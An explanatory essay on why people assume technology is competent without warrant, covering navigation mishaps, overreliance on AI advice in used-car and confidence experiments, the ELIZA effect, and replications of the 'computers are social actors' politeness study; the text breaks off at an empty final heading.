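# Why people assume technology is competent without good reason, and whether teaching about AI's limits helps

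## What it means to assume competence without warrant

People often act as if a machine can do something before they have evidence that it can, and sometimes after being told that it cannot. Engineers and psychologists have studied this habit for decades, at first among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls, and more recently among people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Assuming that a machine is competent is often harmless, since most machines in daily use do roughly what their users expect, but it does harm when people act on wrong output. Researchers want to know why people make this assumption, and whether teaching them about a machine's limits would help.

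Navigation systems provide familiar examples. On 27 July 2026, a 78-year-old driver from Poland set out for a mountain pasture near Krün, in the Bavarian Alps, and followed his car's navigation step by step. The Polish news site Interia (2026) reports in *Polak zaufał nawigacji* that the forest road narrowed and then became a steep footpath, which the local fire chief thought would be difficult even for a tractor. The driver kept going until his wheels slipped off the sides of a wooden footbridge. Rescuers took four hours to bring the car to safe ground.

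### Competence and warrant

Competence is the ability to do a specific task correctly at a given rate. The navigation system in Bavaria presumably had the path in the right place on its map, but that does not establish that a Volvo would fit on it. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 news reports of crashes, strandings and long detours in which a navigation device played a part. Among the incidents whose technical cause they could identify, 53% involved a wrong or missing attribute of the road, such as its width, its surface or the clearance under a bridge. Only 4% involved a road or other object that the map showed wrongly or left out. A collection of failures cannot give a failure rate, and newspapers favour fatal accidents, but the reports do show that the devices could locate a road without establishing that a given vehicle could use it. One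 driver who ended up in a swamp explained that she did not know the area, "so I just thought it was okay".

She lacked warrant, meaning evidence good enough to justify a belief about a system's competence, whether or not the belief is true. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), sorts such evidence into performance (how the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A hundred good routes to city addresses are strong evidence that the device will find the next one, but weak evidence that it can handle a forest track. Knowing that the makers built it for cars is some reason, though a weak one, to expect it to keep cars off footpaths. People rely on purpose early. In an experiment Lee and See describe, operators who had read what an automatic controller was for trusted it considerably from the start.

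A belief can be true without being warranted, or warranted but false. Suppose someone unpacks a new navigation device, assumes that it will find the railway station because it is a computer, and arrives at the station. The belief was true but unwarranted, because the person would have trusted a bad device for the same reason. Some drivers in Edinburgh likely had a warranted but false belief. The city council built steps into Greenside Lane and closed it to traffic, but Apple Maps and Google Maps kept directing drivers down it, as Fortune (2024) reported. A driver whom the same app had guided around the city for years had good evidence that the next turn would be passable, even though it wasn't. The belief stopped being warranted once the steps came into view, and the Bavarian case looks worse because every stretch of narrowing track was evidence against the route.

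A count of wrong turns therefore does not measure how many people assume competence without warrant. It leaves out people who made that assumption but got lucky, and it includes some who had good reason for what they did.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude of expecting that a machine or a person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, the act of using the system's output. To connect the two, they draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they do not much trust. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show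 me the evidence* that people may accept wrong output because of a slip or to escape responsibility for the decision. The Bavarian driver is known to have relied on the system, but journalists only inferred that he trusted it. He may have had doubts and nowhere to turn round.

Trust also varies in scope. A driver may trust a navigation system's arrival time but doubt its shortcut, or may trust the whole device. Lee and See call the narrower kind of trust functionally specific. They also distinguish trust that changes with a system's moment-to-moment condition from trust that reflects only its long-run record. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. If trust kept the crew from stepping in, it had stayed at the level that suited the system before the fault.

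Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how often it is right. A well-calibrated person can still do worse than someone who accepts every answer. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. A client who believes exactly that therefore accepts three answers in four, picked at random, and takes the opposite of the rest. The client is right on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of the questions, while accepting every answer would have given 75%. To do better than 75%, the client needs discrimination, which means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones.

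### Four outcomes of advice

Much of the advice that people now get from machines comes from language models, which are AI systems trained to predict and produce text. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of writing and assigns probabilities to the next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To produce an answer, the system picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable results, and many products also let it search documents. These steps make right answers more common, but they do not make a sentence's fluency depend on its truth. Patterns of grammar and tone appear in nearly all the training text, whereas a particular fact may appear only a few times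 or never, and a sentence about that fact will be equally well-formed either way. Warren and colleagues point to the fluency and persuasiveness of such text as one reason people accept wrong output.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the adviser. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not dealers. Each participant looked at 16 listings, with photographs, technical data and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Beside each listing, they saw the assessment of GPT-5.1, which the researchers had prompted to act as an experienced appraiser. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them.

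Advice is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. As percentages of all trials, the participants' decisions fell out like this:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (75%)** | 54.2% (right decision) | 20.8% (underreliance) |
| **Advice is wrong (25%)** | 15.3% (overreliance) | 9.7% (right decision) |

Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. Overreliance can result from automation bias, in which people use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. People may also underrely on an algorithm because of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate.

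The participants both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. They accepted about 72% of the right advice (54.2 out of 75) and about 61% of the wrong advice (15.3 out of 25), so they were only 11 percentage points more likely to accept advice when it was right. Their final decisions were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Accepting the same share of advice at random would have made them right about 60% of the time, so their judgement about when to accept advice improved their accuracy by about four percentage points.

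Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their rejections did more harm than good. They were still a little better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so people rejecting advice at random would have rejected three correct pieces for each wrong one, while these participants rejected about two.

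"Accepts" in such a table means only that the person's answer matched the AI's. No group in the study judged the cars without advice, and some participants would surely have given the same answers on their own. But that can hardly explain all the matches. Someone who ignored the AI and was right on 72% of the cars would match its wrong verdicts 28% of the time, far less than the observed 61%. The advice therefore influenced participants' answers, unless people tended to misjudge the same cars as the AI, which is possible.

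The overall rate at which people accept an AI's output does not show whether they accept it in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is correct in two cases out of three and people who accept its output in two cases out of three. Their decisions are all correct if they reject only the incorrect outputs, but only a third are correct if every output they reject is correct.

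Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure of judgement. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, each with an explanation in words. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the full display. People who saw the full display accepted the AI's advice more often both when it was right (77.4% against 67.8%) and when it was wrong (about 65% against 56%), which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same increase in agreement could have lowered their accuracy.

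Part of the shift came from an unwarranted belief that the AI was more likely to be right when its photograph verdict and data verdict agreed. When participants could see that the two agreed, they accepted more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and caught fewer of the errors (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Agreement between independent sources is evidence that they are right, but here both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so they could not have discovered this.

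Accepting and rejecting are crude categories when a decision has more than two possible answers. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. How far they went along with the plans the AI named did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, but their choice of plans one step away on the grid did depend on the advice's quality. Recording only whether participants accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this effect.

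### Three senses of "unconscious"

Calling assumptions like these unconscious can mean that people do not notice them, that they deny them when asked, or that they make them without deliberating. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The driver in the swamp may never have asked herself whether the road was passable, though she could say afterwards that she had assumed it was. To detect an unnoticed assumption, a researcher has to record people's thoughts while they work, for instance by having them think aloud, and avoid mentioning the machine's reliability until the end. People have not noticed an assumption if it shapes their choices but they never mention it while working, and then state it readily when asked directly. Eye tracking would help rule out the possibility that they never looked at the relevant part of the screen. Mishra and colleagues did not record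 what participants looked at, so they cannot tell whether people ignored the AI's internal disagreements or failed to see them.

To test for denial, researchers need to ask a person directly and also test that person's behaviour while changing only the point at issue. For example, they could present identical advice labelled "computer" in one case and "human expert" in the other. Saying that the label makes no difference but responding differently to the two labels suggests denial. People sometimes deny what they know out of embarrassment, so researchers also need to make the answers anonymous or reward candour.

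Deliberation is a matter of speed and effort, and many people know that they click "accept" without thinking. Researchers usually test for it by limiting people's time or giving them a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. An assumption that needs no deliberation should persist under these conditions. If it also weakens when people have time and a reason to think, they had been making it without deliberating.

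In their discussion of automatic processing, Lee and See write that people fit new behaviour into old categories without always being aware of it, and that much reasoning about causes goes on outside awareness. They also describe an experiment by Bechara and colleagues that is an example of careful measurement. Healthy volunteers in a gambling task showed a rise in skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. The experimenters could compare when skin conductance, choices and spoken reports each changed. However, the volunteers were judging gambles, not a machine's competence.

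## How fluent language suggests understanding: the ELIZA effect

People may assume that a machine is competent because of how it uses words. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Users typed sentences, and the program replied in the style of a psychotherapist. It held almost no information about the world, but some people told it about their private troubles, and Weizenbaum came to think that they believed it understood them.

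### How the program produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA's procedure in enough detail for a reader to carry it out by hand. The program worked from a script that listed keywords and a set of rules for each. The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated Carl Rogers's style of therapy, in which the therapist often reflects a patient's statements back as questions.

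When a user finished a message, the program looked up each word in turn, swapping words such as "my" and "your" as it went. Some keywords had a rank, and the highest-ranking keyword determined which rules to try. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", because Weizenbaum thought people who talk about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. The program tried the keyword's splitting rules in order until one fitted the sentence, then used a reassembly rule to build a reply from the pieces.

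In one of Weizenbaum's own examples, a user types "You are very helpful". The program finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I", giving "I are very helpful". The first splitting rule requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The next requires "I are" with any number of words on either side, so it matches and splits the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are", and "very helpful". The reassembly rule then puts "What makes you think I am" before the fourth part, and the program types WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL. The same rules would turn "You are a retired bishop" into WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM A RETIRED BISHOP, since they copy the fourth part whatever it means. When a pattern recurs, the program uses the next reassembly rule on its list, which keeps the replies from repeating too soon.

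If a message contained no keyword, the program could type a stock remark such as "Please go on" or use its memory of earlier messages. Its memory produced the cleverest-looking line in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. A young woman had told the program that her father was afraid of everybody. Asked what else came to mind, she typed "Bullies", and the program asked whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come here. "Bullies" was not in the script, so the program had typed the oldest sentence in its memory. That sentence was a reworded copy of one she had typed near the start about "my boyfriend", which the program had stored because it did so whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword. The reply looked as if a therapist had connected the bullies, the father and the boyfriend.

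The original code was missing for decades until Jeff Shrager, who has studied the program's history, found it among Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how he and his colleagues got it running on an emulator of the original computer, where it reproduced the published replies almost exactly. The woman's half of the conversation is less reliable. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several drafts and finds that Weizenbaum tidied the text. The woman hopes to get along with her father in the March 1965 version, but with her mother in the 1966 paper. Weizenbaum may have combined several users into one.

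### What the reader supplies

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. His simplest example is a cash machine that displays THANK YOU at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, though it only displays a phrase that a programmer stored in it. Because the programmer set the phrase to appear when the transaction was over, the customer can rely on it as a sign of that, but not as a sign of gratitude.

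Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can appear ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight that the patient then attributes to the therapist.

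The philosopher Paul Grice gave a general account of such assumptions in lectures in 1967. According to his cooperative principle, people expect each other's remarks to serve the purpose of the conversation, and so to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Listeners use this expectation to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver presumes the passer-by is trying to help, and the reply would help only if the garage were open, so he concludes that the passer-by thinks it is.

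The woman who typed "Bullies" could have reasoned in the same way. A question about her boyfriend would be off the subject unless whoever asked it had seen a connection, so she would look for one and easily find it, since he had made her do something. Her reasoning would have been sound with a human therapist, and it fails here only because nobody had seen a connection. Some apt replies were not accidents, though. Weizenbaum noted that his script contained guesses about people, like the one about "everybody", so a user who found that reply perceptive was responding to a real insight that Weizenbaum had before the conversation began.

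In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, the replies made even less sense because they were random. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* describes how ten students discussed personal problems over an intercom with a supposed counsellor behind a screen, who could answer only yes or no. The students, who did not know the answers were random, found patterns in them and generally thought the advice helpful, although nearly the same question could bring opposite answers. If the answers became especially bizarre, the students still found a kind of pattern by deciding that the counsellor was antisocial. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. People treat each remark as a sign of an underlying pattern, then use that pattern to interpret the next remark.

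The experiment had only ten students, and their satisfaction would mean more if compared with that of students who got genuine advice. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) does report that participants in Garfinkel's yes-or-no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers. Garfinkel thought people were similarly satisfied with ELIZA because they put extra work into making sense of its replies and became more invested in the conversation. The students thought they were talking to a human counsellor, so they had good reason to look for sense in the answers. The experiment shows that a person can find advice coherent even when the answers have no connection with the questions. A user's sense of having had a sensible conversation is therefore weak evidence that the partner understood it.

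Garfinkel later worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. He held that conversation depends on people treating each other as competent until shown otherwise, and on letting some odd remarks pass. ELIZA's users treated the program the same way, much as people are sometimes polite to computers. The habit is reasonable, because people could not talk to each other if everyone had to prove their competence first. Shrager (2024) likewise argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the illusion comes from ordinary interpretation and doesn't require an abnormal error.

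According to Eisenmann and colleagues, users might stop treating ELIZA as a competent partner after several failed attempts to get an exchange back on track. Weizenbaum, by contrast, expected that a puzzling reply might at first improve the listener's opinion of the partner, because the listener would invent a subtle reason for it. That opinion would collapse only when the invented reasons became too strained. In either case, people need to see a failure before they revise their opinion, so a reply that makes sense but is false gives them no reason to do so.

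### What ELIZA's users believed

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or how he had tried to convince them. Ten years later he claimed that very short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). Most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Weizenbaum's best-known ELIZA story is about his secretary. He wrote in 1967 that she had watched him work on the program and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In the version told in a recorded interview, which the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast in 2019, he called her into his office and sat her down at the keyboard, and she again asked him to leave. The Eliza Archaeology project accepts that she used the program, but its researchers have not been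 able to identify her.

By Weizenbaum's account, the secretary knew she was typing to a machine. Her request suggests she wanted to write something private, but people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. His daughter Miriam Weizenbaum told 99% Invisible that his story had always sounded "soaked in arrogance" to her. In her view, the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings, and he mistook that need for stupidity. That need would explain her request at least as well as delusion does, without assuming she was mistaken about the program.

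In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle reported that some ELIZA users tried to trick the program and expose it as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it and make it produce nonsense. Turkle thought they wanted to maintain the illusion that it could respond to them. Since they knew roughly which questions to avoid, they seem to have had a fair idea of its limits.

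Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of computational media, argued in 2008 that the illusion of understanding breaks down in long conversations, which turn into play. He said users either try to make the program produce something ridiculous or help it stay coherent, suspending disbelief as they would with a novel. Users of Woebot, a much later mental-health chatbot, similarly told the psychologist who founded the company behind it that they knew it was just a chatbot, but it felt like a "fun little dude" checking in on them.

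People who help the program by avoiding difficult questions may still be misled, because they see few failures and may later remember that it coped well. Not everyone is playing, either. Eisenmann and colleagues mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 published an interview with the company's chatbot LaMDA and claimed that it had become sentient. His case shows that people with technical knowledge can hold such a belief, but a single case can't show how common it is.

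Weizenbaum had ideas for collecting better evidence. Shrager argues that he built ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret machines, and that its fame as a chatbot obscured this purpose. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed telling people that they were talking to a machine and finding out what the conversation led them to believe about it. He also wanted to make the replies gradually worse to find out when people stopped believing in them. A draft in the MIT archives discusses people who feel understood when their partner has grasped only a fragment of what they said. In a 1962 article on a program that played a board game, he had suggested as a measure, half in jest, the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

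Shrager's theory about Weizenbaum's purpose is open to dispute, since the historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum, wrote that he intended the program to simulate or caricature a therapist's conversation. Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments, and Garfinkel never published his own work with such programs, so nobody knows what share of ELIZA's users thought it understood them, or for how long. The stories are good evidence that people confided in the program and enjoyed it, but much weaker evidence that they were deceived.

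### From fluency to knowledge

A person can feel understood by a program without trusting it on tax law. Weizenbaum worried that the one would lead to the other. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create the illusion of understanding, he wrote, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". The reasoning that would take someone from fluent language to competence has three steps:

1. People who speak fluently and in detail about a subject usually know it.
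2. This system speaks fluently and in detail about the subject.
3. So it probably knows the subject.

It is plausible that people who talk fluently about a subject usually understand it. Learning to talk like a tax lawyer takes a lot of reading, which teaches some tax law along the way. Bluffing is hard to keep up in front of someone who asks questions, and getting caught is embarrassing. Any good language model is also fluent, but it does not follow that the model understands the subject, because these reasons apply to people. A language model's sentences are well formed whether or not they are true.

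Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that half the answers a listener hears are right. When people are answering, 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones sound fluent, because those who don't know tend to hesitate. Out of 100 answers, 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones then sound fluent, so a fluent answer has a 75% chance of being right. Now suppose that a language model is answering, and that 99% of its answers sound fluent whether they are right or wrong. A fluent answer then has a 50% chance of being right, which the listener knew before hearing it. The general rule is

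odds of being right after hearing a fluent answer = odds before × (share of right answers that sound fluent ÷ share of wrong answers that sound fluent).

The ratio in brackets is 3 for the people in this example and 1 for the model. A ratio of 1 means that fluency cannot help anyone tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fluency can still be some guide when comparing systems. ELIZA could not have produced a coherent page about tax, and a system that can very likely holds more information on the subject. A user who trusts a current model because it writes well may therefore be right to trust it on many questions, though for a poor reason. Current models routinely follow a conversation that takes a new direction, so Shrager's comparison with ELIZA, which describes language models as lost at such turns, is out of date. But a modern model's wrong answers are harder to recognise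 than ELIZA's failures were, because they usually look like its right ones.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

If people judge knowledge by wording, their confidence in an answer should change with the wording even when accuracy does not. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025). They showed 301 people in the United States a language model's answers and asked them to estimate the probability that each was right. Each person saw 40 questions. Some got multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

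The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigns to the option it chose, relative to the other options. For a trivia question, the researchers gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

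To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. The average gap was much larger for people's estimates than for the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions, which the researchers had picked to cover the whole range of model confidence. On these questions, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. Participants who expected such systems to be more accurate in ordinary use may have been right.

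That objection has less force against the results on discrimination, measured as how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect discrimination 100%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal numbers therefore contained considerable information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

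A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the confidence expressed in the explanations (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and their length. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically ran to 115 words and short ones to 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in the bare ones, and more confident still when the explanations were long. They did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with discrimination at 54% for long explanations and 57% for the bare statements, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect of length.

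These participants had little ability to check what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. A physicist might well spot a mistake in a long explanation of a collision between two carts, so the result applies to people who know little about the subject, who also have the most reason to ask about it.

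Length is also different from fluency. Even the nine-word statements were grammatical, and a longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words. Participants may have thought that a system with so much to say must know the subject, or the particular reasons may have persuaded them. Knowing that an AI had written the answers could also have raised their confidence, regardless of length. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, interprets the finding as evidence that people mistake length for expertise and don't check whether they understand. This is a reasonable guess, but Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were, not whether they checked anything.

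People trusted an answer less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which a doubtful explanation happened to accompany low model confidence, or a sure one high confidence. Calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset than with the models' normal explanations, although participants' answers to the questions were no more accurate. This suggests that the poor discrimination with normal explanations came at least partly from what the models had written, and that readers could use better cues when they had them.

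Koch describes related later experiments. Li and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved with the confidence that an AI expressed, and that the effect persisted after the AI was gone. Von Zahn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations that show how an AI's reasoning differs from a person's own can help that person decide when to delegate to it. Making an explanation longer does not by itself give people that comparison.

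The models that Steyvers and colleagues used are now old. High confidence would be better founded with a more accurate model, but accuracy alone would not make the model's wrong answers look different from its right ones. In the closest recent comparison, a used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues with the newer GPT-5.1, people accepted both right and wrong advice more often when they received extra verdicts with explanations in words. Because the verdicts and explanations came together, the experiment cannot show how much of the increase was due to the wording.

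## Whether the assumption is unconscious: social responses to computers

Many of ELIZA's users knew that they were typing to a program and still treated it tactfully. Reeves and Nass (1996), two communication researchers at Stanford University, argue in *The Media Equation* that nearly everyone does this with nearly every machine that communicates. They claim that people automatically follow the same social rules with computers and televisions as with other people, and then deny doing so. If this is right, asking people what they think of a machine is a poor way to find out what they assume about it.

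### The claim and the argument from evolution

Reeves and Nass took findings from social psychology, such as that people like those who flatter them, and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. By 1996 they counted 35 such studies.

Reeves and Nass explain the results by evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a brain that responded without checking was rarely wrong. Machines that use language are too recent for evolution to have produced a separate response to them. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing at which the entertainer Shari Lewis had her puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence, and a senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

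If people's social responses to computers are unconscious, age, education and experience with computers should make little difference. Treating a machine as a mere tool should also take effort, so people should do it less when they are tired or busy.

The argument has a gap, because people can learn automatic responses that they did not evolve. Adults read words without trying to, although writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved to read. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) suggest that people have by now also learned routines for dealing with machines, and follow them as thoughtlessly as they follow their routines for dealing with people. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", Nass's name for this line of research.)

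Reeves and Nass insist that they are not describing anthropomorphism, which they define as the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human. They think this belief is rare, whereas social responses are common even among people who consider them inappropriate. Nass did not make this distinction at first. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a talk, Nass (1992) wrote that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation and borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's term "mindlessness", which means acting on familiar categories without attending to what is different about the current case.

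### The politeness experiment

People usually give a kinder opinion of someone when that person asks for it than when a third party does. Nass and two colleagues reported in 1994 that people also rate a computer more kindly when they answer on that computer than when they answer elsewhere.

Their participants were Stanford undergraduates who used computers daily. Each sat at a machine that displayed only text and buttons. The experimenter said the computer would choose 20 facts about American life from a store of 1,000 to suit what the student already knew. After each fact, the student reported how much they knew about the subject, but everyone got the same 20 facts in the same order. The students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer told every student that they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching as it went through the answers. The text used "this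 computer" and never "I" because the researchers wanted as few human touches as possible.

Finally, the students rated the teaching and the scoring on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Some did this on the computer that had taught them, some on an identical computer elsewhere, and some on paper.

Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. Ratings given on paper were also lower than those given on the same computer. The same-computer ratings varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, since polite answers tend to resemble each other. The book describes a sample of 22 people, but the full report by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) has 30. The report also includes a second experiment, in which computers with voices produced the same result.

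When the researchers revealed their prediction, all the participants in the book's version said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. None of them recalled thinking of a programmer either, which is evidence against the explanation that they were sparing the programmer's feelings. Those who had used two computers also assumed that one person had programmed both, so sparing that person's feelings would have given them no reason to be franker on a different computer.

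The experiment had no human tutor for comparison, so it shows only that people treat two computers differently, not that they treat computers as they treat people. Aharoni and Fridlund make the same criticism of many studies in the field, and note that those with a human comparison mostly found considerably weaker responses to computers. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that their partner was a person in the next room. Those people did far more to establish a relationship than the others did. The equation in Reeves and Nass's title is therefore too strong, even if people are somewhat polite to computers.

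### A direct replication

For almost thirty years, researchers tested the idea on new devices without repeating the original experiment. Heyselaar (2023) repeated it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, using the original scripts, a plain desktop computer, and 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The original had only ten people per condition.

| | Original | Replication |
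|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The politeness effect did not appear in the replication. The original test statistic of 3.5, with ten people in each group, implies a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations (3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), which is very large for a social experiment. The replication's figures are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

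Heyselaar attributes the result to novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing, and had rarely if ever used one that taught them and commented on their answers. People rate new technology generously at first, then less so over time. Novelty alone doesn't explain the result, because both groups of students had used the same novel tutor and only one rated it highly. Novelty would need to have a more specific effect, such as leading people to fall back on social rules because they have no others for the situation. That is possible, but it is a different claim, and it gives up the idea that evolution fixed the response.

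Alternatively, the original difference may have been mostly luck. With ten people per group, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look large, whatever the size of the true effect. One replication, done three decades later in another country, cannot show whether the effect has faded or was never that large.

Heyselaar also admits that she could not get the original model of computer and that she tested only politeness, not the many other social rules that Nass's group studied. Participants may also have been polite on both machines because they assumed that all computers are now connected and that the first would have access to what they typed on the second. Both groups' ratings match those of the polite students in the original study, which fits this explanation fairly well, though it is risky to compare averages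 from studies thirty years and an ocean apart. Ratings on paper might have settled the matter, because few people would expect a computer to have access to them, but Heyselaar left that condition out on the ground that paper differs from a screen in other ways.

### Phones, robots and age

Gambino and colleagues count a smartphone version of the experiment among the theory's successes, but its results were mixed. In Würzburg, 108 people took a lesson and a test on a phone that then displayed praise for itself. People who rated the teaching on that phone gave higher ratings than those who used their own phones, but not significantly higher than those who used another unfamiliar phone of the same model, which was the closest match to the original comparison. A person's own phone differs from a laboratory's in many ways besides not being the phone that gave the lesson.

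The evidence for the politeness effect is weaker with robots. FORRT's page on *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists one replication attempt, which Leichtmann and Nitsch made with robots in 2020, and marks it as failed.

In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied consideration instead of politeness. They lent 32 people a small robot called Cozmo, which recognises faces and displays emotions, for three days. Before and after, each person chose one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that the robot would choose next. Taking a blue pen leaves the robot a choice of colour, so the researchers counted it as considerate. After three days people rated Cozmo as more human-like, but they did not choose more considerately. People can therefore see a machine as more human-like without treating it more socially, the reverse of what Reeves and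 Nass described. The test may have been unfair, since a robot has no use for a pen. In a second study, which used objects of equal value to people and robots, people were more considerate than in earlier work, but describing the robot as human-like still made no difference.

None of the Cozmo participants had dealt with a social robot before, which counts against the novelty explanation. Heyselaar, who also co-wrote this study, had sorted earlier experiments into successes with new technology and failures with familiar technology. Because the results were already known, the technology in failed experiments could easily have been labelled familiar to fit the explanation.

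*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* provides better evidence of change over time. It found no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but did find one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The suggested cause is familiarity with computers, but people in their forties have used computers for most of their lives, so exposure alone should have weakened the effect in them too. Growing up before computers were widespread may matter more than how much people have used them since. The result for such a narrow age band also needs to be confirmed in a new sample before anyone relies heavily on it.

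### Specialist televisions

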